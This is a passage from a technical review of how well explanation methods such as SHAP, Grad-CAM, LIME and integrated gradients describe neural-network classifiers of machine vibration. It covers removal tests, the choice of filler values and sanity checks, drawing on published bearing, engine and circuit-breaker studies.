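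Their second case, a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy, is more worrying because the misleading maps looked sensible. For a normal beat, the time and time-frequency maps highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would examine. In the frequency map, much of the credit went to 0 Hz, the signal's average level, which had the highest score in 44.3% of test recordings. A sensor offset that differed between healthy and faulty recordings could mislead a vibration classifier in the same way.

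The resolution of a domain also limits what a map can show. Vielhaben and colleagues built signals from sine waves and trained a small network to report which of four frequencies were present. Since it was almost always right, they assumed a good explanation would put all its positive credit on those frequencies. The frequency map put 94% of its positive credit there. Time-frequency maps of the same network put 80% there with windows half as long as the signal, 67% with windows a quarter as long, and 36% with windows a tenth as long. Shorter windows could not separate the frequencies, so the credit spread to neighbouring ones.

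Grouping neighbouring features into patches has a similar effect. It is attractive because some domains have more features than the signal has samples. In the *SHEP* simulation, a recording of 2,000 samples became 5,330 time-frequency cells or 2,678 cyclic-spectral cells. The largest patches reduced the cyclic-spectral cells to 65 features. In the envelope domain, they joined 16 lines spaced 5 Hz apart, so a single 80 Hz patch contained the impact rates of both faults, 100 and 125 Hz. Chen and colleagues found that patches of this size made the contributions of the two components indistinguishable, though the overall attribution remained correct. With medium patches, 20 Hz wide in the envelope domain, the contributions could still be distinguished. For the bearing in the worked example, a patch from 80 to 160 Hz would cover both the outer-race frequency of 108 Hz and the 132 Hz sideband of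 an inner-race fault.

### Is a clearer map more faithful?

A frequency map with one spike at the bearing's outer-race fault frequency (BPFO) is easier to read than a time-domain map of 16,000 coloured samples. But part of the improvement comes from the transform, which would concentrate a periodic signal into a few peaks whatever the classifier did, so the map's faithfulness to the classifier needs separate evidence.

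The best evidence for changing the domain comes from a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Kechris and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 3% of features and measured how far the estimate moved. Removing the highest-scoring frequencies moved it by 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring time samples and 9 for random frequencies. The large margin over random frequencies shows that the network depended on the frequencies that scored highest.

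The margin over samples is harder to interpret, because neighbouring samples still trace a wave when a few are missing, while removing one frequency can remove the heartbeat altogether. When Kechris and colleagues removed half of all features, the gap narrowed to 127 against 105. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that this kind of test cannot compare domains accurately, because removing features creates different artefacts in each domain.

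They also found that the simplest map was not always the most faithful. On a spoken-digit network, they ran an insertion test like those on Grad-CAM's maps, where a higher score is better. With their layer-by-layer method, frequency maps were the simplest but scored 0.66, while time maps scored 0.73. With integrated gradients, frequency maps scored 0.60 and time maps scored 0.34. The best domain depended on the attribution method, at least by this imperfect measure.

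Moving from time to time-frequency may do little to make SHAP explanations more faithful. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) applied KernelSHAP to three kinds of classifier on nine public data sets, once to the time samples and once to a time-frequency representation. Average faithfulness was 0.131 for the samples and 0.128 for time-frequency, a difference much smaller than the variation between classifiers. Robustness, which measures how stable an explanation is, rose from 0.59 to 0.70, so an engineer who judged by repeatability alone could wrongly conclude that the explanations had also become more faithful.

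The best domain also varies from one data set to another. Kechris and colleagues compared Fourier scores with scores on the cepstrum, a transform that turns evenly spaced spectral lines into a single peak. They measured faithfulness by how much the prediction changes as the top-ranked features are removed. The cepstrum led by 0.80 to 0.14 on one data set, and Fourier led by 0.77 to 0.24 on another. They warn that a domain chosen from mistaken prior knowledge will still produce clean-looking maps.

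## How can an explanation be tested, and what have the tests found?

A single peak at a fault frequency in an explanation map may come from the classifier, the signal or the transform, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They build data in which they know what separates the classes, remove the highest-scoring parts of a recording and check how the output changes, or scramble the classifier and check whether the explanation changes. Each test can expose some bad explanations, but vibration signals complicate all three.

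### Signals with a known difference

People can check a heat map of a dog photograph by seeing whether it highlights the dog, but they can't check a heat map of a vibration signal that way. Mey and Neufeld therefore built the artificial signals mentioned in the Grad-CAM section, whose two classes differ in only one respect. Each signal is the sum of two steady tones and a lower-frequency chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily to imitate a machine speeding up. In one class they clipped the chirp, holding it at 0.7 or −0.7 wherever it would have gone further. Clipping adds harmonics at multiples of the chirp's frequency. The tones are the same in both classes, so a good explanation should not highlight them.

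One network was trained on frequency maps, which stack the spectra recorded at successive shaft speeds, and another on order maps, which divide each frequency by the shaft speed. On an order map, a vibration whose frequency is proportional to shaft speed forms a straight line, while a tone of constant frequency forms a curve. Both networks classified every test signal correctly.

Mey and Neufeld then compared Grad-CAM with two other methods. LRP-Z is the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the layer-by-layer method that Vielhaben and colleagues used. Global LIME is their own variant of LIME. It swaps whole frequency bands between the two classes across the entire data set and finds which swaps change the output most. On the frequency maps, the methods marked the following:

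| Method | Clipped chirp | Normal chirp |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The harmonics, but not the tones | Regions with no apparent information about the class, especially above the tones |
| LRP-Z | More of the harmonics, but also the tones | The chirp and the tones |
| Global LIME | A broad band just above the chirp | The same band |

Mey and Neufeld wanted a method that marks what distinguishes the classes, leaves out everything else and explains individual recordings. No method met all three conditions. Global LIME came closest to the right region, but its bands are coarse and it produces a single explanation for the whole data set.

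They judged the maps by eye, and their display choices affected what they saw. For example, they drew the LRP-Z maps on a logarithmic colour scale, which brightens weak values, and they acknowledge that this may be why the tones were visible.

The correct explanation is also less certain than it seems. Clipping a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 0.7 creates harmonics, but it also lowers the amplitude of the original frequency to about 0.81. One network could detect the harmonics and another could measure the strength of the chirp, and both could reach 100% accuracy. Mey and Neufeld expected a good explanation of the normal class to mark the chirp, but they also accepted the band above it that Global LIME marked, because with only two classes the absence of harmonics is as informative as their presence. Both explanations are reasonable, and the data alone do not show which one describes the network.

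### From artificial signals to a real motor

Mey and Neufeld repeated the comparison on recordings from a motor whose shaft was unbalanced with weights. An imbalance pushes on the shaft once per turn, so an engineer would expect the evidence to follow the shaft speed. Accuracy was about 98% on the order maps, slightly lower than on the frequency maps.

As expected, Grad-CAM strongly marked the vibrations that rise with shaft speed on the frequency maps. It marked them much less on the order maps, where the contrast between relevant and irrelevant regions was low. On the frequency maps, LRP-Z mainly marked resonances at constant frequencies, with little difference between the balanced and unbalanced motor, but on the order maps it clearly marked the first two multiples of the shaft speed. Global LIME marked frequencies below 500 Hz and near 2,000 Hz. On the order maps it marked mostly multiples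 below 10, with further bands at 14, 17 and about 24.

These differences do not prove that any explanation is wrong, because the networks for the two kinds of map were trained separately and may have learned different things. But an engineer who saw only the frequency maps would prefer Grad-CAM, and one who saw only the order maps would prefer LRP-Z. Both would be judging plausibility, by how much the picture looked like an imbalance. Mey and Neufeld suggest a more direct check, removing every part of the input that scored zero and seeing whether accuracy holds up, but they left it for later work.

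In *DiffLIME*, Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz used real recordings to build a test with a known correct answer. They sorted signals from the Case Western bearing benchmark into ten typical envelope shapes, invented a label for each shape, and trained a classifier to predict the labels. A good explanation should rank the matching shape first. Their method did so in 40% of cases and placed it in the top three in nearly 60%. Random ranking would give 10% and 30%, so the method did better than chance but still often ranked the matching shape too low. It consistently misranked one of the ten shapes.

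### Scoring explanations against SHAP

SHEP, the fast approximation to SHAP from the last section, shows how a study can have a known answer and still measure something else. Where SHAP averages over every group of features, Chen and colleagues keep only the two extreme groups:

remove_i = f(x) − E[ f(x with feature i taken from the background) ]

add_i = E[ f(background with feature i taken from x) ] − E[ f(X) ]

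SHEP_i = ½ (remove_i + add_i)

SHEP tests each feature by removing it from the complete recording and, separately, by adding it to background recordings. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. In one frequency-domain test, SHEP took 11.6 seconds per recording, while SHAP took 61.3 seconds even when limited to five random feature orders.

With two features, the extreme groups are the only groups, so SHEP equals SHAP exactly. With three or more, the two can differ a great deal. Suppose a classifier gives a fault score of 1 when at least two of three signs are present, and 0 otherwise. The recording has all three signs and the background has none. SHAP gives each sign a third of the credit. SHEP gives each sign zero, because the score stays at 1 when one sign is removed from the recording and at 0 when one sign is added to the background. Redundant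 signs like these are realistic in bearings, because a fault produces a whole series of harmonics.

Chen and colleagues tested SHEP on the simulated signals described in the last section. The healthy class also had its own component, with a random carrier frequency and impact rate, and the noise was as strong as the signal. For a recording of the 125 Hz fault, the remove score picked out that fault's component, while the add score picked out the other fault's component, which was missing from the recording.

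Their numerical score, however, compares SHEP with SHAP rather than with the construction of the data. It is the cosine similarity between the two methods' scores, which is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. SHEP scored well above two simpler methods that only mask or rescale features. On the Case Western recordings and on a private set of gearbox recordings, most of its similarities exceeded 0.8. This is good evidence that SHEP can stand in for SHAP, but a perfect copy of SHAP would score 1 even where SHAP misleads. In the earlier two-feature example, SHAP gave the BPFO peak a score of −1 because of an input that never occurs, and SHEP would give it the same score.

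The reference SHAP scores were also imprecise because five random orders leave sampling error, so some of the disagreement may come from SHAP. Chen and colleagues say that the lack of quantitative measures and known answers remains an obstacle for real machines.

Even a direct comparison with the data's construction would have been inconclusive because, as the last section noted, the network could have told the two faults apart by their carriers alone. When an explanation disagrees with a known rule in the data, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may have learned a different rule that also works. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building the answer into the network instead, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did by cutting the connections to part of an image, and Kechris and colleagues did with hand-designed filters. Such tests give firm answers, but only about networks altered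 or designed for the purpose.

### Removing what the explanation marks

Removal tests don't require knowing the correct explanation in advance. If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts of the signal it scored highest should change the classifier's output more than removing the parts it scored lowest. Because the signal has a fixed length, researchers replace the chosen parts with a filler such as zero, which is called occlusion.

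The deletion and insertion tests both work this way. A deletion curve plots the classifier's confidence as the tester hides parts of the input, starting with the highest-scoring, and a steep fall is a good sign. An insertion curve starts from an input made entirely of filler and plots confidence as the tester restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a steep rise is a good sign. Researchers often call the steepness of the deletion curve selectivity, but *DiffLIME* uses the word for the effect of removing unimportant features.

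For some inputs, the classifier's confidence falls whichever parts the tester removes. To allow for this, the tester can run the deletion twice, starting once with the highest-scoring part and once with the lowest. The degradation score is the average gap between the two confidence curves. If confidence falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first run and to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the second, the gaps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the degradation score is 0.47. A score near zero means that the order made little difference, and a negative score means that the parts ranked lowest mattered more.

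Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, ran a removal test on vibration and sound from a circuit breaker, a switch that cuts off current in a power grid. They imitated faults by changing its spring tension and the oil in its damper. A network trained only on healthy operations compressed each spectrogram, a clustering algorithm sorted the compressed versions into five groups, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the groups. Hsu and colleagues explained this classifier with integrated gradients, not SHAP or Grad-CAM.

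They then replaced up to 30% of the spectrogram's pixels with zeros, either in order of attribution or at random. The classifier's confidence changed significantly more when they followed the attributions, and they conclude that the highlighted pixels are important for the grouping. The result rules out a meaningless ranking, but how much more it shows depends on the value used to replace the pixels and on the comparison with random order.

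### Why beating random order is easy

Most of a spectrogram is quiet background. Suppose it has 10,000 cells, the fault fills the 500 loudest, and the classifier uses 100 of those. Removing 500 cells at random would remove about 5 of the 100 that matter, while removing the 500 loudest would remove all 100. Ranking cells by loudness would therefore easily beat random order, even though the ranking doesn't use the classifier and so explains nothing about it.

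A better control is a ranking that uses the signal but not the classifier, such as a ranking by loudness or by difference from an average healthy recording. Hsu and colleagues computed such differences as a first look at each fault but did not use them as a control in the removal test. A partly wrong explanation can also pass the test. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a region that cannot affect the network's output would probably still beat random order, because most of its highlighting is elsewhere.

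Comparing explanation methods with one another is a stricter test, but it only shows which is better. Solis-Martin and colleagues compared DiffLIME with ordinary LIME and with TS-MULE, a version of LIME for time series. Ordinary LIME makes altered copies of each sample by adding random noise. DiffLIME makes them with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic signals, so its copies look more like vibration. It also scores properties such as the envelope shape and the strongest frequencies. The comparison covered two public bearing data sets, Case Western and JNUB, and used a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step) for each.

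| Classifier and data | Method | Coherence (higher is better) | Selectivity (higher is better) | Stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Case Western | LIME | 0.365 | 0.702 | 1.035 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.331 | 0.669 | 0.727 |
| | DiffLIME | 0.380 | 0.707 | 0.507 |
| LSTM, Case Western | LIME | 0.209 | 0.674 | 0.652 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.185 | 0.712 | 0.350 |
| | DiffLIME | 0.213 | 0.677 | 0.307 |
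| Convolutional, JNUB | LIME | 0.254 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.263 | 0.848 | 0.410 |
| | DiffLIME | 0.282 | 0.842 | 0.383 |
| LSTM, JNUB | LIME | 0.175 | 0.750 | 0.572 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.181 | 0.762 | 0.450 |
| | DiffLIME | 0.183 | 0.755 | 0.309 |

Coherence measures how much confidence drops when the relevant features are removed, so it is the column closest to faithfulness. DiffLIME led in every row, but by small margins, and its selectivity was about the same as LIME's. The large gain was in stability, where DiffLIME's explanations changed about half as much as LIME's between similar recordings.

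By Solis-Martin and colleagues' counts, the two Case Western networks classified only 68% and 55% of segments correctly. Each segment had 128 samples, enough for one or two outer-race impacts at most. The researchers say they did not try to optimise the classifiers, which is fair for a comparison of methods, but the results may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

### Stable explanations can still be unfaithful

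A method that produced the same picture for every recording would be perfectly stable but useless. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that real methods can also have this problem. They used NASA data on simulated aircraft engines, and their networks predicted how many cycles of use an engine had left instead of naming a fault. They compared integrated gradients, occlusion and attention weights. Attention weights record how strongly a Transformer, one kind of network, draws on each moment of its input.

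On one set of engines, zeroing the 20% of input values that each method ranked highest moved the prediction by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients, 35 for occlusion and 13 for attention. Some of that gap may be due to the network, because the attention weights came from a different one than the other scores. When Nguyen and colleagues added slight noise to the input, all three rankings stayed almost the same, with a correlation of about 0.98 before and after, so attention was as stable as the other two even though it was the least faithful in the first test.

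They also trained the same network a second time from a different random start. The rankings from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The explanations could still be accurate, because the networks may have learned to rely on different sensors. However, an explanation of one trained network does not describe the network design in general, still less the engine.

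### What the filler does to the signal

Hiding part of a recording makes it unlike the recordings the classifier was trained on. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. The same problem affects how SHAP computes its scores, so a removal test may share SHAP's errors instead of exposing them.

Deleting samples from a vibration signal can make a faithful explanation look wrong. Suppose a classifier detects an outer-race fault from impacts that arrive 108 times a second, and the explanation correctly marks the samples around each impact. Setting those samples to zero leaves background noise that is interrupted 108 times a second. The noise's envelope dips at regular intervals, so the envelope spectrum still has a peak at 108 Hz. The classifier may therefore keep reporting the fault, in which case the deletion curve barely falls.

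The choice of filler also affects tests on spectrograms. Hsu and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which zero is a reference level, not silence. Their attributions compared each pixel with an average healthy spectrogram, but their removal test replaced pixels with zeros, so a missing pixel meant different things in the test and the explanation. Using healthy values instead would have matched the explanation better.

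The choice of filler, the values that replace deleted parts of an input, can change which explanation method scores better. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods with several fillers on four public sets of time series. For one network on Wafer, a set of sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing, occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.329 when they filled the gaps with a local average and −0.164 when they used random noise. Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, scored 0.172 and 0.084 on the same network. Occlusion therefore looks about twice as good as Gradient SHAP with the local average, but worse than an uninformative explanation with random noise.

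*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that, for images too, the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the filler. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, Grad-CAM and an attention-based method took the top two places in deletion tests with every filler, but which of them came first depended on the filler. A published ranking is therefore hard to use if the filler isn't reported, and more convincing if it holds across several fillers.

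### Tests that work for one class only

Baer and colleagues also found that removal tests can work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a classifier has learned that flat, quiet stretches mean a healthy machine, and the tester replaces the removed parts of the signal with zeros. In a faulty recording, removing the impacts makes the signal look healthier, so the classifier's confidence in the fault falls, as it should. In a healthy recording, the zeros also make the signal look healthier, so confidence stays high whatever order the parts are removed in, and a perfect explanation and a random one both score about zero.

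To expose this, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the scores of the classes:

Δ = ½ |DS_1 − DS_0|

On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, they filled with zeros and explained a network called InceptionTime. The penalty removed almost the whole score:

| Method | Average degradation score | After the penalty |
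|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 |

They used 300 recordings from each class, so an average of 0.173 and a penalty of 0.173 imply a score of about 0.35 for one class and about 0 for the other, a difference the average alone does not show. The fillers with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. Such differences may also explain an earlier result by Schlegel and Keim, which Baer and colleagues cite. With 16 different fillers, at most about 60% of samples changed their predicted label in most data sets.

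A zero for the healthy class could mean that the explanations of healthy recordings are bad or that the test cannot judge them. To find out, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, combined removal tests with data for which the correct explanation was known. They hid one pattern (a step, a pulse, a sine wave or a ramp) at a random position in a noisy series of 150 time steps. In each of the eight data sets, the two classes differed only in the strength of the pattern or only in its length. Two kinds of network learned to tell the classes apart, with accuracy of at least 90% in all but one case.

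Baer and colleagues then scored the same attributions by how well the highest values covered the hidden pattern and by the degradation score. Coverage was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. Across individual recordings, the two scores were only weakly related, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

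When the removal test and the comparison with the known answer disagree, either could be at fault, because the known answer has the same weakness as Mey and Neufeld's signals. A network can recognise a step from its edges and ignore the flat part between them. A faithful explanation would then mark only the edges and score badly against the known answer because it covers little of the pattern. Baer and colleagues mention this possibility, and the step patterns did score low in both ways. An explanation that does well on both tests has fairly strong support.

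### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed tests of whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. These tests need neither a known answer nor a filler. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels contain no information about the real classes, that network's accuracy on new data is no better than guessing. If an explanation looks the same for the original network and for one with random weights or shuffled labels, it cannot be describing what the original network learned.

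On image networks, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, which supplies its sharp detail. However, on one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for a large image network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the failing methods.

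In the weight test, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The sizes of the scores still resembled the originals, but their signs did not. The outline remained because the method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the weights are. Given a vibration spectrum with a tall peak at BPFO, a method that multiplies by the input would tend to mark the peak even for a network with random weights, and an engineer would see a convincing explanation of a model that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against relying on visual inspection alone.

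None of the vibration and circuit-breaker studies in this section reports either test, although the weight test needs no new data and little computation. The closest equivalent for bearings is Decker and colleagues' comparison of two networks on one recording, but both networks were trained on real labels.

Failing the weight test does not always mean that a method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network's filters respond to it, and a trained network should use it, so a correct method may draw similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now marked the espresso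 for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

So the same method failed on one task and passed on another. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use an explanation that is independent of the model, but they conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A recording of a single damaged bearing resembles the lone digit, because the impacts may be the only structure in it. A recording with two faults, such as a damaged bearing and a chipped gear, would be closer to the paired photographs if its label depended on only one of them.

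Passing the weight test proves little, as Grad-CAM's blind-zone failure shows. SHAP in its general form would pass almost automatically, because it works from the classifier's outputs, which change when the weights are scrambled. In the two-feature example, the scores changed with the constant c, which would count as a success under the weight test even though the two models agreed on every real recording.

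## Do model-agnostic and model-specific methods err in different ways?

Model-agnostic and model-specific methods tend to err for different reasons, although the name "SHAP" covers members of both families. A model-agnostic method such as KernelSHAP uses the classifier's actual outputs, but mostly on inputs that no machine produced. A model-specific method such as Grad-CAM uses the real recording, but it relies on only some of the network's internal quantities and assumes that they show what matters. This difference makes the weight test easier for model-agnostic methods.

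### What each family needs

Errors in a model-agnostic method come from the filler values that replace hidden samples, the way samples are grouped and the number of altered copies of the signal, not from the classifier's design. An engineer can use such a method even on a sealed monitoring unit whose maker reveals nothing about the model.

A model-agnostic method can also explain a whole chain of processing steps. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a heart-ultrasound system in which five networks feed a second layer of models, whose averaged output may then be recalibrated. The researchers applied SHAP to that final output but had to apply Grad-CAM to each network separately. Fault alarms often come from a similar chain of filter, feature extraction, classifier and threshold, and Grad-CAM explains only the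 convolutional part of it.

Model-specific methods avoid most of the choices about how to group features and what values to put in place of removed ones. Grad-CAM runs the network only on the original recording, so it creates no off-distribution inputs. Its errors come from the network's architecture, the choice of layer, and the gradients, which shrink toward zero when the output levels off.

### SHAP belongs to both families

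| Version | What it uses besides the model's outputs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP, KernelSHAP | Nothing | Unrealistic mixtures of recordings; sampling of feature groups |
| TreeSHAP | The splits in the decision trees | Choice of conditional or interventional scores, but no sampling of groups |
| DeepSHAP | Activations in every layer, for the recording and the background data | Layer-by-layer rules that only approximate Shapley values |
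| GradSHAP | Gradients at points between the background data and the recording | Approximation by gradients; sampling of the points |

Model-agnostic and model-specific methods can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose a network's fault score is the impact energy minus the background noise, or zero if the noise is larger. The recording being explained has an impact energy of 2 and a noise level of 1, so its score is 1. The single background recording has 0 for both values, so its score is 0.

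KernelSHAP and permutation SHAP average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Impact energy adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets 1.5. Noise adds 0 if it comes first, because the score cannot fall below zero, and −1 if it comes second, so it gets −0.5. DeepSHAP compares impact energy minus noise in the recording with the same subtraction in the background. The difference of 1 passes through to the output unchanged, so impact energy gets 2 and noise gets −1. GradSHAP follows a straight line from the background to the recording. Impact energy exceeds noise everywhere on that line, so the gradients are 1 and −1, and the attributions are again 2 and −1.

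The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. They differ from the other pair because they include an input with noise but no impacts, which is not on the straight line. DeepSHAP and GradSHAP agree here only because neither uses that input.

KernelSHAP and GradSHAP also produce different kinds of unrealistic signal. KernelSHAP splices two recordings together, while GradSHAP blends them, so at the midpoint of the blend the network receives both at half strength. Blending avoids the sudden jumps that splicing creates, which helps with a classifier that reacts to impacts, but the blended signal can contain the vibration of two machines at once.

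The label "SHAP" doesn't always show whether a study used a model-agnostic or a model-specific method. *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (2026), on validating automotive software, uses integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, all of which need the network's internals. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on malaria images, combines Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Score-CAM and SHAP to cover both gradient-based and gradient-free explanations. Its version of SHAP is gradient-based, so only Score-CAM is gradient-free.

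The heart-ultrasound researchers used TreeSHAP for their boosted-tree model and KernelSHAP for the others, a sensible choice that they reported clearly. But if the boosted trees and the support vector machine had received different scores, part of the difference could have come from the change of SHAP version.

### Five methods on bearings, batteries and engines

In their survey, Cummins and colleagues cite Mey and Neufeld's comparison to suggest that model-specific methods may outperform model-agnostic ones where they apply. They also report that Grad-CAM performed best of five methods on predictive-maintenance data. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023), the original study, compared Grad-CAM with LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency maps. Saliency maps score each input value by the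 gradient of the output. The study treats LRP as specific to neural networks, while the survey lists it as model-agnostic.

Solís-Martín and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict remaining useful life, a number rather than a fault class, for bearings run to failure, fast-charged batteries and simulated aircraft engines. They computed eight scores for the explanations on 256 recordings from each data set. For LIME and SHAP, they grouped neighbouring time steps into segments, tried five fillers for replaced segments and ran the network on 1,000 altered copies of the recording per explanation. These two methods took about ten times as long as the others. Grad-CAM had the highest value on three of the eight scores for bearings, four for batteries and five for engines.

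Solís-Martín and colleagues give the full engine results in their preprint. Three of the scores are shown here, with two of the five fillers:

| Method | Stability | Selectivity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (modified) | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.196 |
| LIME, zeros | 0.554 | 0.835 | 0.160 |
| LIME, uniform noise | 0.109 | 0.560 | 0.166 |
| SHAP, zeros | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.152 |
| SHAP, uniform noise | 0.027 | 0.581 | 0.125 |
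| LRP | −0.037 | 0.599 | 0.180 |
| Saliency maps | 0.055 | 0.450 | 0.174 |

Grad-CAM's five wins are weaker than they sound. Two are ties with several other methods that also scored 1.000, on whether identical inputs get identical explanations and whether different inputs get different ones. Another is congruency, the standard deviation of coherence, and it is hard to see why more variation should count as better. Coherence is also doubtful. It is the change in prediction error after removing the *unimportant* features, which should be small for a faithful explanation, but the paper counts a large change as a win. The fifth win is on stability, which does not measure faithfulness.

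Selectivity, which here is a form of the deletion test, is the closest of the eight metrics to a test of faithfulness. LIME and SHAP with zeros both beat Grad-CAM on it. Their lead may be partly artificial, because the paper's example of removing features is setting them to zero, and explanations built with the same filler as the test have an advantage. The choice of filler mattered more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. SHAP's selectivity was 0.800 with zeros, which represent each sensor's average reading in these standardised data, and 0.581 with uniform noise.

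The study also used a modified Grad-CAM. The standard method averages gradients into a single weight per channel. Solís-Martín and colleagues added a weight that can differ between sensors and another that can differ between moments, which partly undoes the averaging. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each added weight, and compared every convolutional layer. The third layer scored best for bearings, the first for batteries and the second for engines. They chose these settings using the same scores they then compared, so the results show what a well-tuned Grad-CAM can reach. The standard method applied to the last layer would probably score lower.

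The bearing results provide little evidence about fault frequencies. Each input held 256 samples recorded at 25,600 samples a second, which is 10 ms of signal. Even at the test rig's fastest speed of 1,800 revolutions a minute, the shaft makes less than a third of a turn in that time. Each input therefore contains one or two impacts at most, so the network can hardly measure their rate, and no explanation of it could correctly point to the outer-race fault frequency (BPFO).

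The engine table does not support a general ranking of the families either. Saliency maps, which are model-specific, had the lowest selectivity, while LIME with zeros, which is model-agnostic, had the highest. On breast-cancer images, *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) found SHAP and integrated gradients stronger and more stable than CAM methods and LIME across most network designs, especially on transformers. This result also does not favor one family, since integrated gradients is model-specific and LIME is model-agnostic. The survey's suggestion seems reasonable for a network that ends in global average pooling, where Grad-CAM is exact at the last convolutional layer, but it has little support as a general rule.

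### SHAP and Grad-CAM on human movement

*Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of SHAP and Grad-CAM, but it tests them on recognising human movement, not machine faults. The networks it used read the positions of body points over time. One data set contained everyday actions such as picking something up, and the other contained 557 videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy. The study used DeepSHAP, a model-specific version of SHAP, with 100 background recordings. Grad-CAM is also model-specific, so the study does not compare model-agnostic with model-specific methods.

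Tempel and colleagues weakened the network's connections to the body points that each method ranked highest, then measured the loss of performance. For all three actions they tested, Grad-CAM's ranking caused a larger drop than SHAP's, and both caused larger drops than a random order. At first, SHAP's ranking caused an equal or slightly larger drop than Grad-CAM's, but for two of the actions performance stopped falling after about four to six points. On the infant videos, performance fell sharply after four points with Grad-CAM's ranking and steadily with SHAP's.

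The researchers warn that this test may favour Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM scores body points directly inside the network and the test changes the network at those same points. SHAP scores input features such as position, velocity and acceleration, which the researchers then had to combine for each point. Changing the input instead might have changed which method did better.

Grad-CAM's results also depended on the layer. When Tempel and colleagues took Grad-CAM from a layer that weights whole moments in time, the removal test on the infant videos became erratic, because that layer activates all the body points together. Maps from that layer had a rank correlation of −0.13 with maps from the convolutional layer next to it, compared with 0.24 in the network trained on everyday actions. Maps from earlier layers had correlations between −0.14 and 0.16 with those from the late layer. Tempel and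 colleagues take this as a sign that SHAP is better for scoring individual input features. The comparison shows that Grad-CAM's maps change with the layer, but it does not test whether SHAP's scores are right.

The methods differ more clearly in speed. On the everyday actions, Grad-CAM took 0.06 hours, while SHAP took 3.22 hours for one pass with 20 background recordings and about 16 hours for the five passes needed to cover all 100.

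### When agreement between methods is evidence

SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked the body points differently on both data sets. Engineers often run several methods and trust a result when the methods all produce it. Whether this is justified depends on why the methods make mistakes.

Suppose two methods each name the most important of 15 sensors, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 14 sensors, both will name the right sensor in 64% of cases and the same wrong sensor in about 0.3%, so when they agree, they are wrong less than 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a bad filler, always leads both methods to the same wrong sensor, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time.

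*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanations of light-aircraft maintenance problems on this kind of agreement. Its classifier assigns Cessna 172 flights to 19 maintenance problems from 15 engine and electrical sensors, with 77% accuracy. Wei, Chen and colleagues applied input gradients, occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to 30 correctly classified flights per problem, and kept only the sensors that all four methods ranked in the top five.

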